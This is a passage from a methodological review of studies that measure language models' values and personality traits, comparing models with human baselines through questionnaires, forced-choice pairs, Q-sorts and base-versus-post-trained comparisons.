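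Compared with people, the models more often drew morals about security and benevolence, which were already common in the human answers. They less often drew morals about power, achievement and hedonism, which were rarer. This looks like an exaggerated version of the human ranking, but the models also express values more plainly. GPT-4o, as the judge, found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals and in only 2.6% of the models' morals. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. These judges may recognize values more easily in model-written sentences.

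The human sample may also be slightly unrepresentative. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because they closely resembled model output, which suggested that people had used AI to write them. If people had written some of these themselves, the replacement made people look less like models than they are. Putting the discarded morals back did not change the conclusions about how similar the texts were.

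Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, studied the reasons people and models give for moral judgments. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 replies from other users. They had each model judge each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. A program then extracted the values mentioned in the reasons, and the researchers grouped those values into 60 categories.

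Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values in their answers, while the people's top ten made up only 35.2%. The table shows seven of the shared values.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% | 4.1 |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% | 3.3 |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% | 5.0 |
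| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% | 1.9 |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% | 1.3 |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% | 1.2 |

The models have some emphases of their own. If they only exaggerated human preferences, the most popular human values would have the highest ratios. But well-being has the highest ratio despite being near the bottom of the human top ten, and compassion, which is second among people, has a ratio of only 1.5. We might expect an adviser to mention autonomy, care and well-being, so the difference may partly reflect the models' role as assistants.

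The 81.6% figure also calls for caution, because hundreds of people with different concerns will mention more values than one model that answers hundreds of times. The people had also read the original posts, while the models read versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to disguise their source. Still, the models probably share a narrow outlook. When the researchers drew judgments from a mixed panel of models, the average difference between models and people in the share who found the behavior acceptable was 0.22, only slightly below the 0.25 for the best single models.

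### One set of ratings, two conclusions

The averages from Lau and colleagues show how models can seem both close to people and far from them. The squared distance between the two columns of raw ratings is 30.2. Using the formula from the previous section, it divides as follows:

| Source of the distance | Squared distance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation: models give higher ratings overall | 15.5 | 51% |
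| Scatter: models' gaps are wider | 13.6 | 45% |
| Shape: the pattern of highs and lows differs | 1.1 | 4% |

The same ratings could therefore support either view, depending on whether a researcher reported the correlation of 0.98 or the raw distance.

Huang and colleagues rely on correlations, which ignore how high the scores are overall and how widely they spread. When they plotted individual people and models on a map of their advice choices, the two groups fell in different regions, which they attribute to models having higher absolute scores. But each respondent's shares add up to 100%, so no one can score higher on every value. Since the average profiles have nearly the same shape, the most likely explanation is that models have wider gaps between their scores on different values. This suggests some exaggeration even in the study that most clearly supports the mirror view.

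Zhang and colleagues rely on distances, which include all three sources. They could center their scores and recalculate the distances to see how much comes from elevation. This would not remove all of the disagreement, because their way of assigning survey items to values produces a different ranking for people as well as for models. We can't tell how much of the rest is due to the models until someone gives both instruments to the same models and people.

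The two views could also both be true, since models could closely resemble one another and still be near the human average. The studies mostly agree that models are more alike than people are, but disagree about how close the models as a group are to that average. On Schwartz's own questionnaire, which is the best evidence about his ten values, they are fairly close to the human consensus.

### Matching an average is a weak test

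Resembling the average person is easier than it sounds, because averaging cancels out differences between people. In the previous section's example, one person's profile correlated about 0.71 with the average. If people's departures from a shared profile are unrelated, the average of 47 such people's profiles correlates with the shared profile at about 1/√(1 + 1/47), or 0.99. A model that has only learned which answers are popular would resemble the average more closely than most people do.

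Of the 75 models Lau and colleagues studied, 56 scored higher than the median person on similarity to the average human profile. They warn against concluding that these models are more human than humans, and suggest that models give regular, stereotyped answers while individuals have quirks.

A harder test is whether a model can reproduce the differences between groups of people. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the *Value Portrait* replies from the standpoint of various kinds of people, and compared the results with questionnaire answers from 37,498 people in the European Social Survey. GPT-4o got the direction of the sex difference in tradition wrong, scoring men 0.58 higher than women, while women scored 0.11 higher in the survey. It also did not reproduce the steady rise in conformity, tradition and security with age among Europeans. The two sets of scores come from different instruments,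 so their sizes are hard to compare.

Models also match human answers less well when people disagree with each other. In Russo and colleagues' dilemmas, models came close to the human judgments when nearly all the commenters agreed. When they were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" judgments from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, because the models often gave the same verdict every time.

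These failures show that a model can match the average human answer without capturing much else about human values. A model can still have values of its own without predicting individuals' answers or reproducing their disagreements.

### Origins that a finished model cannot reveal

Several of these teams attribute the values they found to post-training. Huang and colleagues, for example, say alignment training explains the models' near-identical choices. But the average choices of 47 people, who have had no such training, correlate 0.99 with the models' choices. If the sensible option is usually obvious, any model that understands the question will choose it, at whatever stage of training it learned to do so.

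Han and colleagues similarly suggest that models score high on benevolence and low on power because developers trained them to be safe. Their results also point to an effect of model size, since within a family of models, the larger ones had clear preferences while the smaller ones gave similar scores to every value. Larger models may be better at telling what a reply expresses, which would widen the gaps between their scores for different values even if all the models had the same post-training.

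Zhang and colleagues explain the shared core in three ways in different parts of their paper. They call it a direct result of alignment practices, then attribute it to the combined effect of pretraining text and rewards from human feedback, and finally describe it as "a deterministic byproduct of parameter compression". They mean that a network too small to memorize its training text has to learn general patterns instead, including patterns of judgment. Finished models would resemble one another under any of these explanations, so only a comparison with base models, which the researchers also made for some model families, can begin to distinguish between the three.

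Differences between companies' products don't settle how much of a model's value profile is trained in, either. In Lau and colleagues' study, reasoning models were less like people than fast, cheap models were, and the researchers suggest that training models to be more capable may also sharpen their stated priorities. But the products also differ in size, age and pretraining text, and the researchers accept that they cannot isolate the effect of any training method.

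The low rating for agency is perhaps the best candidate for a trained-in priority in any of these surveys, though it may predate post-training. Models rate agency even lower than people do, and developers have an obvious reason to train models not to pursue goals of their own. But people also rate agency lowest, and pretraining text includes many stories and warnings about machines that escape human control.

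## Forced-choice and sorting tasks

On a rating questionnaire, a respondent can give top marks to every admirable statement. In a forced-choice task, the respondent sees two statements and must choose the one that fits better. We learn little from the choice if one statement is obviously more respectable than the other.

Suppose a statement's appeal to a respondent is t + λs, where t is how well it really fits, s is its social desirability, and λ is how strongly the respondent leans toward answers that look good. A rating reflects the whole sum. A choice between two statements depends on the difference

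(t₁ − t₂) + λ(s₁ − s₂)

If the statements are equally desirable, the second term is zero however large λ is, and only the real fit matters.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) used a personality questionnaire in which "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" each had a desirability score of 9 out of 9. The statements are a well-matched pair because someone who wants to look good can rate both highly but gains nothing by choosing one over the other. If we replace the second statement with "Am the life of the party", which scored 6.47, anyone who wants to look good will choose "Respect others", even if the other statement describes them better.

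### A questionnaire that is harder to fake

Okada and colleagues started with 98 statements about the Big Five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement 30 times for how desirable it is in an adult. As a check, both models also rated 100 adjectives that people had rated in earlier research, and each model's ratings correlated 0.95 with the human ratings.

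An optimization program then picked 30 pairs of statements. The statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and each trait had to appear 12 times. The program first made the largest desirability gap in any pair as small as possible, then minimized the total gap across all pairs. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered the questionnaire while playing 50 invented people. The researchers had drawn their trait scores at random and turned the scores into written descriptions. The models answered twice as each persona, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. For each pair of statements, they marked on a seven-point scale which one described the persona better, and by how much. They also rated the same 60 statements one at a time.

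To measure faking, the researchers subtracted each persona's honest score from its good-impression score, then divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction with ratings, but only four did with matched pairs.

A questionnaire that produced random scores would also be impossible to fake, so the researchers checked whether the honest answers recovered the traits they had assigned. For most models, the correlation between estimated and assigned traits was at least 0.50 with matched pairs, though it was often higher with ratings. This comparison puts the pairs at a disadvantage, because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 choices. But noisier scores also make the shifts more variable, which lowers the measure of faking, so some of the drop from 45 to four may come from lost precision.

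The study measures personality, so it bears on values only by analogy. Matched pairs could plausibly make a value questionnaire harder to fake too, but they might need to be matched differently for a model that answers as itself. For example, "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" both scored 9 as qualities of an adult, but a model might consider one of them more fitting for an assistant. Such a model also has no assigned profile, so researchers couldn't check its answers against one.

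### Benevolence against power

Forcing a choice does little to remove the human consensus if the options are badly matched. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) had eight models choose between all 45 pairs of Schwartz's ten values in professional dilemmas. The models wrote the dilemmas themselves from short specifications, covering seven fields such as medicine, law and defense. Each model faced 14,175 dilemmas. A value's win rate is the share of dilemmas involving that value in which the model chose it.

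Universalism or security came first in all eight models, and benevolence came third in seven. Power or hedonism always came last. Lee gives the full ranking for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose win rates correlate 0.81 with Schwartz and Bardi's averages for adults in 13 nations. Excluding the value of power, the correlation is still 0.69.

Most people would also choose benevolence over power. On the 21-item portrait questionnaire, the average European scores 1.44 points higher for benevolence than for power. Assuming the gap between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about 88% of Europeans rate benevolence above power. A model that always picks benevolence would then be making the same choice as most Europeans.

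The models did differ from people on hedonism, which ranked last for six of them but ranks in the middle for most human samples. The professional settings probably explain much of this difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose hedonism in 18% of its defense dilemmas and 49% of its healthcare dilemmas. Power did better in defense, where Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 66% of the time, compared with 43% overall. Even within a field, a model that wrote five dilemmas to the same specification made the same choice in all five only 57% to 69% of the time. The rankings therefore depend partly on which dilemmas the models wrote.

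### What the format fixes in advance

Each of Lee's dilemmas has exactly one winner, so the ten win rates must average 50%. This gives every respondent the same elevation, as centering does, and creates the same sum-to-zero artifacts.

Scatter can still vary, but wide gaps between win rates show consistency rather than strong preferences. A respondent who always follows the same order of values has win rates of 100%, 89%, 78% and so on down to 0%, whether those preferences are strong or slight. Lee ran the models at temperature 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token, so a model could choose the same value every time because of a very slight preference. We therefore can't tell from win rates whether a model exaggerates the human ranking.

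A complete ranking of the ten values also gives every respondent the same scatter, because everyone has to use each rank once. Two respondents can then differ only in shape.

Statistical models can sometimes recover elevation from choices. Okada and colleagues estimated how strongly each statement appeals to a persona and treated each choice as depending on the difference in appeal between the two statements. This works better when some pairs match a statement indicating more of one trait with a statement indicating less of another, as roughly half of theirs did. Schwartz's portraits all indicate more of a value. If a respondent cared one point more about every value, and all the portraits were equally sensitive to this, the difference within each pair would stay the same and no analysis of the choices could detect the change.

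### Sorting 140 moral statements

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models do a Q-sort, a task in which respondents sort statements into columns of fixed size. They sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from −4 to +4, with 28 places in the middle column and eight in each end column. Every completed sort has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.14, so the distance between two sorts depends only on their correlation.

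The 35 people lived in 22 countries, but the researchers recruited them through personal networks, and 31 were under 35. Each model ranked all the statements ten times at each of two temperature settings. A program then placed the ranked statements in the columns.

The researchers used factor analysis to group people who sorted the statements alike. It produced three factors, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). The names fit poorly. The typical sort for Liberty & Accountability has care for the vulnerable in the top column and a statement against government control of information in the bottom one. The bottom column of the typical sort for Empathic Protection includes a statement that unequal pay for the same work is unjust.

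Some people may have reacted to the bad thing a statement describes without noticing that the statement condemns it. The instructions reserved the bottom column for "extremely unacceptable" principles, which would make this mistake easy. If many people made it, the human results are a doubtful standard for judging models.

The models did not clearly share any of the three viewpoints. Zheng and colleagues left them out of the factor analysis, so the models have no factor loadings in the strict sense. The researchers instead correlated each model's average sort with the typical sort for each factor and kept the highest correlation for each model. The median of these correlations was 0.14 and the maximum was 0.33.

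These figures don't show that the models fall outside the human range. Recalculated from the published sorts, the correlations among the three human viewpoints are only about 0.35, 0.10 and −0.02. Such low correlations are unsurprising because the analysis favors viewpoints that differ, but they mean there is no single human ordering for a model to match.

The researchers also compared how statements group together in human and model sorts, and found a similarity of at most 0.37 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This result is hard to interpret because the human grouping reflects differences between viewpoints, while a model's grouping reflects differences between repeated runs, which may be mostly random. Two Qwen models each gave the same ranking every time, so they had no differences to analyze. The quality check required only that each statement appear exactly once, so a model that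 copied out the list in order would have passed.

The prompt's wording also had a large effect. When the researchers rephrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sort correlated only 0.10 with the original at one temperature setting and 0.30 at the other. Sorts that vary this much with wording can't be expected to match people's sorts closely.

The task also provides little evidence about benevolence and power. Of the 140 statements, 56 concern universalism, 26 concern benevolence and only two concern power, so respondents mostly had to choose among good causes. A model could easily disagree with people about those choices and still share their ranking of the ten values.

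### Pairs that divide people evenly

A better test of whether a model's values are distinctive would use pairs with no clear winner in the human ranking. The adult averages from 13 nations suggest some candidates.

| Pair | Average ratings | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction and universalism | 4.42 and 4.42 | 0.00 |
| Universalism and security | 4.42 and 4.38 | 0.04 |
| Achievement and hedonism | 3.85 and 3.73 | 0.12 |
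| Stimulation and tradition | 3.08 and 2.85 | 0.23 |
| Benevolence and power, for contrast | 4.72 and 2.35 | 2.37 |

If people choose universalism over self-direction half the time and a model does so 80% of the time, human consensus can't explain the difference. But even if people rate the two values equally on average, they may not split evenly on a particular pair of statements, because one statement may be more appealing. Average ratings also vary between groups. Students rate self-direction a third of a point above universalism.

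A researcher should write many pairs of statements, test them on the human baseline group, and keep the pairs that split the group about evenly. The statements in each pair should also look equally desirable, since people may split evenly even when one answer looks better. If a model with no preference chose independently on 100 such pairs, it would usually pick the universalism statement between 40 and 60 times. A result well outside that range would show that the model differs from people.

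A researcher could split respondents evenly even between benevolence and power by pairing a modest kind of benevolence with an attractive kind of power. But the attractive statement might then no longer be about power. One of the two power statements in Zheng and colleagues' set praises seeking high status "for outstanding achievements", so it is partly about achievement.

### Desirability as bias or as substance

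A serious objection to matching values on desirability is that desirability may be part of what a value questionnaire is supposed to measure, since Schwartz defines values as desirable goals. Personality is different, because a person can be talkative whether or not anyone admires it. If a researcher adjusts statements about benevolence and power until they are equally attractive, the choices can no longer show that most people find benevolence the better goal.

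In *Value priorities and social desirability*, Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues (1997) tested whether socially desirable answers reflect a response style or people's actual values. A response style should lead people who seek approval to rate all values as more important, or to copy the priorities of those around them. If the answers reflect actual values, approval-seekers should care more about values that support social harmony (conformity, security, benevolence and tradition) and less about values that can disturb it, such as power, hedonism and self-direction. Results from 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students supported the second explanation. They found weak evidence that approval-seekers rate all values higher and no evidence that they copy others.

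Most people rank self-direction high and tradition low, but people who seek approval tend to value self-direction less and tradition more, so the wish for approval doesn't simply push people toward the consensus. Danioni and Barni (2021), in *Value priorities, impression management and self-deceptive enhancement*, confirmed the substantive finding for impression management, the deliberate effort to look good, but found a different pattern for self-deceptive enhancement, in which people sincerely think too well of themselves.

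Personality research further supports the view that socially desirable answers carry real information about the respondent. Bou Malham and Saucier (2016), in *The conceptual link between social desirability and cultural normativity*, review evidence that correcting personality scores for desirable responding makes them worse at predicting job performance. They argue that people need to know their culture's norms to give desirable answers, and that this knowledge is useful in life. They also suggest that someone who denies being dishonest may be describing a standard they try to meet. That would be a mistake on a personality test but not on a value questionnaire, which is meant to measure such standards.

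Some evidence for bias in self-reports comes from tests that measure reaction times. In *The Relationship between Self-Report and Indirect Measures of Values*, 73 people sorted words with two keys as fast as they could. Words about power shared a key with words meaning "important" in one round and with words meaning "unimportant" in another. People who respond faster in the first round presumably associate power with importance. The test showed no overall preference between power and universalism, or between achievement and benevolence. But on the portrait questionnaire, the same people rated benevolence highest of these four values and power lowest. People who scored high on impression management rated benevolence and universalism higher and power and achievement lower, but impression management scores were not linked to reaction times.

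The paper also describes a 2017 study by Dentale and colleagues in which reaction times favored power and achievement. Those reaction times correlated with how participants divided fictitious money with another person, while questionnaire scores correlated only with how people described their own behavior. This is the best evidence that questionnaires make people look kinder than they are. But another study found that reaction times favored universalism over power, so the indirect tests give conflicting results. The sample of 73 was also small, and the questionnaire scores for power and universalism had low reliability.

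Correlations with desirability scales can't settle the dispute, because people who seek approval would rate benevolence highly whether they valued harmony or only claimed to. The scales may also be poor at detecting faking. Bou Malham and Saucier cite a study in which scores on such a scale did not predict how much people changed their answers about values when told to make a good impression.

The case for treating socially desirable answers as evidence of behavior is weaker for language models than for people. People who know the norms may also have the self-control to follow them, in which case their desirable answers would help predict their behavior. A model can learn the norms from text without following them, and Song and colleagues found only a modest correlation between models' questionnaire profiles and the replies they favored.

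Matching the options in each pair on desirability removes much of what people agree on, roughly as subtracting a human baseline from the scores does. Matched pairs are therefore a poor way to measure a model's whole hierarchy of values, since a model that shows no preference in them may still value kindness as much as people do. They are much better suited to finding where a model departs from people. Researchers could give models both matched and unmatched pairs and see which choices better predict the advice the models give. If the unmatched pairs did better, that would be evidence that desirability carries information about models' values too.

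## The same model measured before and after post-training

Developers often release an open model in two versions, a base model and the assistant they made from it. Both versions learned from the same pretraining text, so any difference in their value profiles should come from the later training. Comparing both with human answers shows whether post-training moved the model toward those answers or away from them.

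### Two parts of the shift

We can write each version's centered profile as b·c + d, where c is the human baseline, b is the slope along it and d is the distinctive component. Subtracting the base model's profile from the finished model's gives the post-training shift for each value v:

shiftᵥ = (b_after − b_before)·cᵥ + (d_after,ᵥ − d_before,ᵥ)

The first term is movement along the human consensus. If b rises, post-training has widened the gaps between values in the usual human order. The second term is movement away from the consensus, or back toward it if training removed an oddity. Since c is uncorrelated with d in both versions, the squared sizes of the two parts add up:

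Σ shiftᵥ² = (b_after − b_before)²·Σcᵥ² + Σ(d_after,ᵥ − d_before,ᵥ)²

The table shows an invented model with only four values. The model's slope rises from 0.4 to 1.2, and its base version has no distinctive component.

| Value | Human baseline | Base model | Finished model | Shift | Along the consensus | Away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +1.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
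| Self-direction | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Tradition | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Power | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

The squared shift is 1.70, of which 1.60, or 94%, lies along the consensus. So post-training mostly gave this model stronger versions of priorities that people already have. Self-direction is a partial exception, because its centered score rose by only 0.2 when the general widening of the gaps would have raised it by 0.4. Post-training therefore slightly favored tradition over self-direction.

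The formula starts from centered scores and so leaves out any change in the model's mean rating.

### Four pairs on the portrait questionnaire

Song and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind on Schwartz's values. They used four pairs: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. (The first number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

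Base models can't reliably write out a rating, so the researchers scored each item for both versions from the probabilities the model gave to the numbered options, averaged over both orders of the scale. Both versions got the same plain prompt, without the special markers that normally show where a user's message begins. This makes the versions comparable, but the prompt differs from the finished model's usual input. The finished models' profiles from this method had rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.98 with the profiles from their ordinary written answers.

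The table shows how much three scores rose after post-training and how closely the base model's ranking of the ten values matches the finished model's.

| Pair | Benevolence | Universalism | Agreeableness | Rank correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | −0.09 | +0.24 | 0.87 |
| Gemma3-4B | +2.22 | +2.14 | +0.76 | 0.15 |
| Gemma3-27B | +1.06 | +0.83 | +0.90 | 0.88 |
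| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +1.05 | +1.06 | +0.34 | 0.85 |

The agreeableness scores come from a separate personality questionnaire with a five-point scale. Song and colleagues report that scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average.

The count of 11 is weaker evidence than it appears. One of the rises, for benevolence in Qwen2.5-7B, was only 0.003 points. Benevolence and universalism also moved almost together within each pair, so they are hardly separate tests. These two values rose a great deal in one pair, rose by about a point in two, and hardly changed in the fourth.

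The last column, which bears more directly on where the ranking came from, shows that in three of the four pairs the base model already ranked the values much as the finished model did. Finished models' rankings on the 40-item and 21-item questionnaires correlated only 0.74 on average, so post-training changed the ranking in these three pairs no more than switching to a shorter questionnaire typically does. Since the finished models generally favor benevolence and universalism over power, their base models probably did too.

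Gemma3-4B is the exception, and its base model may not have been answering the questions meaningfully. The value each item was meant to measure explained only 19% of the variation in the model's ratings, less than the 23% expected from assigning items to values at random. But the same base model reached 46% with portraits reworded to make the values less obvious, so it wasn't simply unable to read them. Excluding the Gemma3-4B pair lowers the average rise in the three scores from 0.88 to 0.60.

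### Would the rise survive centering?

The scores for benevolence and universalism are raw ratings, so they may have risen only because the models rated every portrait higher. That would also explain why the two values rose by similar amounts, but they are neighbors on Schwartz's circle and might rise together anyway.

Centering doesn't change the gap between benevolence and power, so knowing that gap would help settle the matter. But Song and colleagues don't report the base models' scores for all ten values, so readers can't calculate the gap or split the centered shift into its two parts.

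Other figures in the paper give some indirect evidence. In all four pairs, the value a portrait describes explained more of the variation in ratings after post-training. Adding a constant to every rating can't produce this, so something besides elevation must have changed. But that share can rise just because a model rated portraits of the same value more alike, even if the gaps between values stayed the same.

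The rise in agreeableness is harder to explain by elevation. Four of the nine agreeableness items are reversed, such as one about starting quarrels. If a model agreed one point more with every item, five items would raise its score and four would lower it, so the score would rise by only 0.11. The actual rises were 0.24 to 0.90. The models' personality answers also did not become consistently more orderly. On average, the trait an item measures explained 38% of the variation in ratings before post-training and 36% after. These results are fairly good evidence that post-training changed how the models describe themselves.

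For values, post-training most likely widened existing gaps, which raised b and left the ranking much the same. The stable rankings fit this explanation, but it remains a guess until someone publishes the full profiles.

### The same pairs on replies to users

Song and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two models in each pair assigned to the *Value Portrait* replies. This method suits base models better than a questionnaire, because base models are trained to assign probabilities to text.

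On this measure, the same three scores rose after post-training in seven comparisons and fell in five, and the average change was zero. The ranking of the ten values again stayed fairly stable, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between versions.

The replies did shift consistently across the ten values taken together. The researchers compared shifts using the cosine, which is 1 if two shifts have the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosines between different pairs' reply shifts ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. But within each pair, the reply shift did not match the questionnaire shift, with cosines from −0.30 to 0.14 and a mean of −0.10. Post-training also didn't bring the reply and questionnaire profiles closer together, as their average rank correlation was 0.32 before and 0.34 after.

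The mismatch concerns only changes in the profiles' shape, because the researchers standardized each profile before subtracting and computing the cosines. Standardizing removes differences in how spread out the scores are, so if post-training had doubled every gap between scores in a model's questionnaire profile, the measured shift would be zero. In three pairs the questionnaire profile hardly changed shape, so much of the measured shift may be noise, which pulls a cosine toward zero.

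The consistency of the reply shift also needs checking, because it may not reflect values. Every model scored the same fixed replies, so if post-training makes all assistants favor, say, longer or more polite text, the same replies will gain probability in every pair, and the averages for each value will move together whatever the tags mean. In a separate analysis of eight finished models, the value tags explained no more of the variation in the replies' probabilities than random tags would. Song and colleagues could test this by shuffling the tags and seeing whether the cosines between pairs stay high.

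### More agreeable, less neurotic and less variable

Personality studies have found similar changes. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families with their post-trained versions. The models answered questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperature settings.

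Han and colleagues then tested which traits predicted whether a set of answers came from a post-trained model. Higher openness, higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism did, while extraversion and conscientiousness did not. The coefficients come from a logistic regression, so they are changes in log-odds. With the other traits held constant, a score one standard deviation higher in openness (coefficient 1.48) multiplies the odds that the model is post-trained by e^1.48, or about 4.4. The same increase in agreeableness (0.74) roughly doubles the odds, and the same increase in neuroticism (−1.20) cuts them to about a third. The paper incorrectly interprets the openness coefficient as a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations between the two groups.

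A tendency to agree with every item could explain part of the openness result, because agreeing raises the score on eight of the ten openness items. It can't explain the neuroticism result, because agreeing also raises the score on most neuroticism items, and the post-trained models scored lower.

Post-trained models' answers also varied less than base models' answers, by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation. The drop was significant for every trait except agreeableness. In the post-trained models, all five traits predicted self-regulation, mostly in the same directions as in people, while in the base models only conscientiousness and agreeableness did.

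These changes could mean that post-training gives a model a more settled character, or that it teaches the model to read the items and give the respectable answer. A base model that often answers at random would have scattered answers and scores near the middle of the scale, so learning to give respectable answers would make it less variable, more agreeable and less neurotic all at once. The post-trained models' behavior doesn't favor the settled-character explanation. In tasks on risk-taking, bias, honesty and flattery, only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

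An older comparison suggests that most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, introduced TRAIT, a test of 8,000 everyday scenarios with four possible actions each. They used it to follow one model, Llama2-7B, through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimization. On a 100-point scale, its agreeableness rose by 22.9 points in the first stage and only 0.6 in the second. Its psychopathy fell by 49.8 points and then 1.4.

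Lee and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning causes most of the change in a model's traits. For seven of the eight traits, the instruction-tuning data leaned in the same direction as the change. The preference data were nearly balanced, so a less balanced set might have had a larger effect. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer questions, so a large change at that stage could partly reflect better answering rather than a shift in traits.

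Openness rose with post-training in the six pairs of one personality study but fell by 8.2 points in the Llama2-7B comparison of the other. The studies used different tests, and a shift measured with one may not appear on the other. An openness item on the Big Five questionnaire is about whether the respondent has an active imagination, while a TRAIT item is about what to do in a situation, where the conventional choice may often be the sensible advice.

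### Base models that answer by position

The main weakness of the matched-pair design is that a base model's answers may not reflect values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, 2026) put opinion questions to the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, and recorded the option each model gave the highest probability. In every set of questions, all three models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues concluded that these answers can't be read as values and left them out of their analysis.

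But recording only the top choice discards some information. Suppose a base model gives the kinder of two options a probability of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The model's top choice is the first option both times, which looks like pure position bias. But the kinder option's average probability is 0.55, a slight lean toward kindness. Song and colleagues averaged probabilities over both orders, which is why they could find some structure in base models' answers.

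But averaging the two orders can overstate the effect of post-training. If a base model always favors the same position regardless of the portraits, its ratings average to exactly 3.5 on every value of a six-point questionnaire. Its centered profile is then zero everywhere, and so are b and d. The post-training shift would equal the finished model's whole profile, and the researcher would credit post-training with everything, including priorities that the base model had learned but couldn't express in this format. Gemma3-4B may come close to this case. Its benevolence score rose by 2.22 on a scale that ends at 6, so the base model can't have scored above 3.78.

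Most base models probably fall between the extremes. Let w be the share of a model's answers that depend on content, and suppose the rest depend only on position. After averaging over both orders, the observed centered profile is

w·(b·c + d)

If post-training raises w from 0.3 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, a model with a true slope of 1.2 will have an observed slope of 0.36 before and 1.08 after. This shift of 0.72 along the human consensus comes entirely from the model learning to answer the question, though it could be mistaken for the model learning new values.

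Such a change multiplies every centered score by the same factor, here 3, so the base and finished profiles have exactly the same shape. If the shape changes more than it does between repeated tests, learning to answer can't be the whole explanation. In the three stable pairs of Song and colleagues, the shape changed little, so that explanation fits them well. Qwen2.5-7B fits in a different way, since its benevolence and universalism scores did not rise.

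Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, give the most thorough evidence that base models may answer at chance. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US government questionnaire, and recorded the probability each model gave to each lettered answer. They repeated the questions with the answers in different orders, using every possible order for most questions, and averaged the results.

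To measure how evenly a model spreads its probability over k answers, they used normalized entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

The entropy H is 1 if all answers are equally likely and 0 if the model always gives the same one. With the answers in their standard order, models of different sizes had very different entropies. After averaging over orders, the base models all had entropies of about 1 on every question, whatever their size. Almost all the apparent differences between them came from biases such as favoring the answer labeled "A".

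The entropy of post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, so these models did respond to content. But they favored "A" about as strongly as base models did, and post-training did not consistently bring their answers closer to the US population's. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions. An earlier study found that reinforcement learning moved models toward the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this shift could be an artifact of the models' answering habits.

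Their questions may understate what base models can do on a value survey. A language model has no sex, health insurance or income, and the text before a question about them doesn't indicate who is answering, so an even spread across the answers is a reasonable prediction. But most people lean the same way on a question about kindness and wealth. The base models Song and colleagues tested are also newer, and in three of their four pairs, the value an item measured explained 49% to 50% of the variation in base-model ratings, well above chance.

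The order of the answer options can still affect a model's answers after post-training. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half the answers from models built on Phi-3-mini-Instruct, a small post-trained model. The paper reports that the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be about one point on a six-point scale, as large as most of the rises in benevolence. A before-and-after study that presents the options in only one order could therefore mistake a change in how the model responds to option order for a change in values.

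The same problem affects the base-model comparison by Zhang and colleagues. They found that instruction tuning always moved a model's profile and made its answers less scattered. Qwen models moved almost directly toward the human average, while early Llama models moved well off that direction, and Llama 3.1 less so. But a base model that answers at random would score near the middle of every scale, so learning to answer would by itself move its profile and make its answers less scattered. The direction of the move is more informative, but it depends on a human baseline in which power ranks unusually high.

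### Better ways to survey a base model

A researcher can first check whether the base model can use the questionnaire, for example by describing a person who loves money and asking the model to answer as that person would. If its ratings for power don't rise, its ordinary ratings can't be trusted. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use a similar check in the training experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They describe one side of a value conflict and ask the model which of two answers expresses it, then average the probabilities over both orders of the answers. A model passes a question only if it chooses the correct answer for each side.

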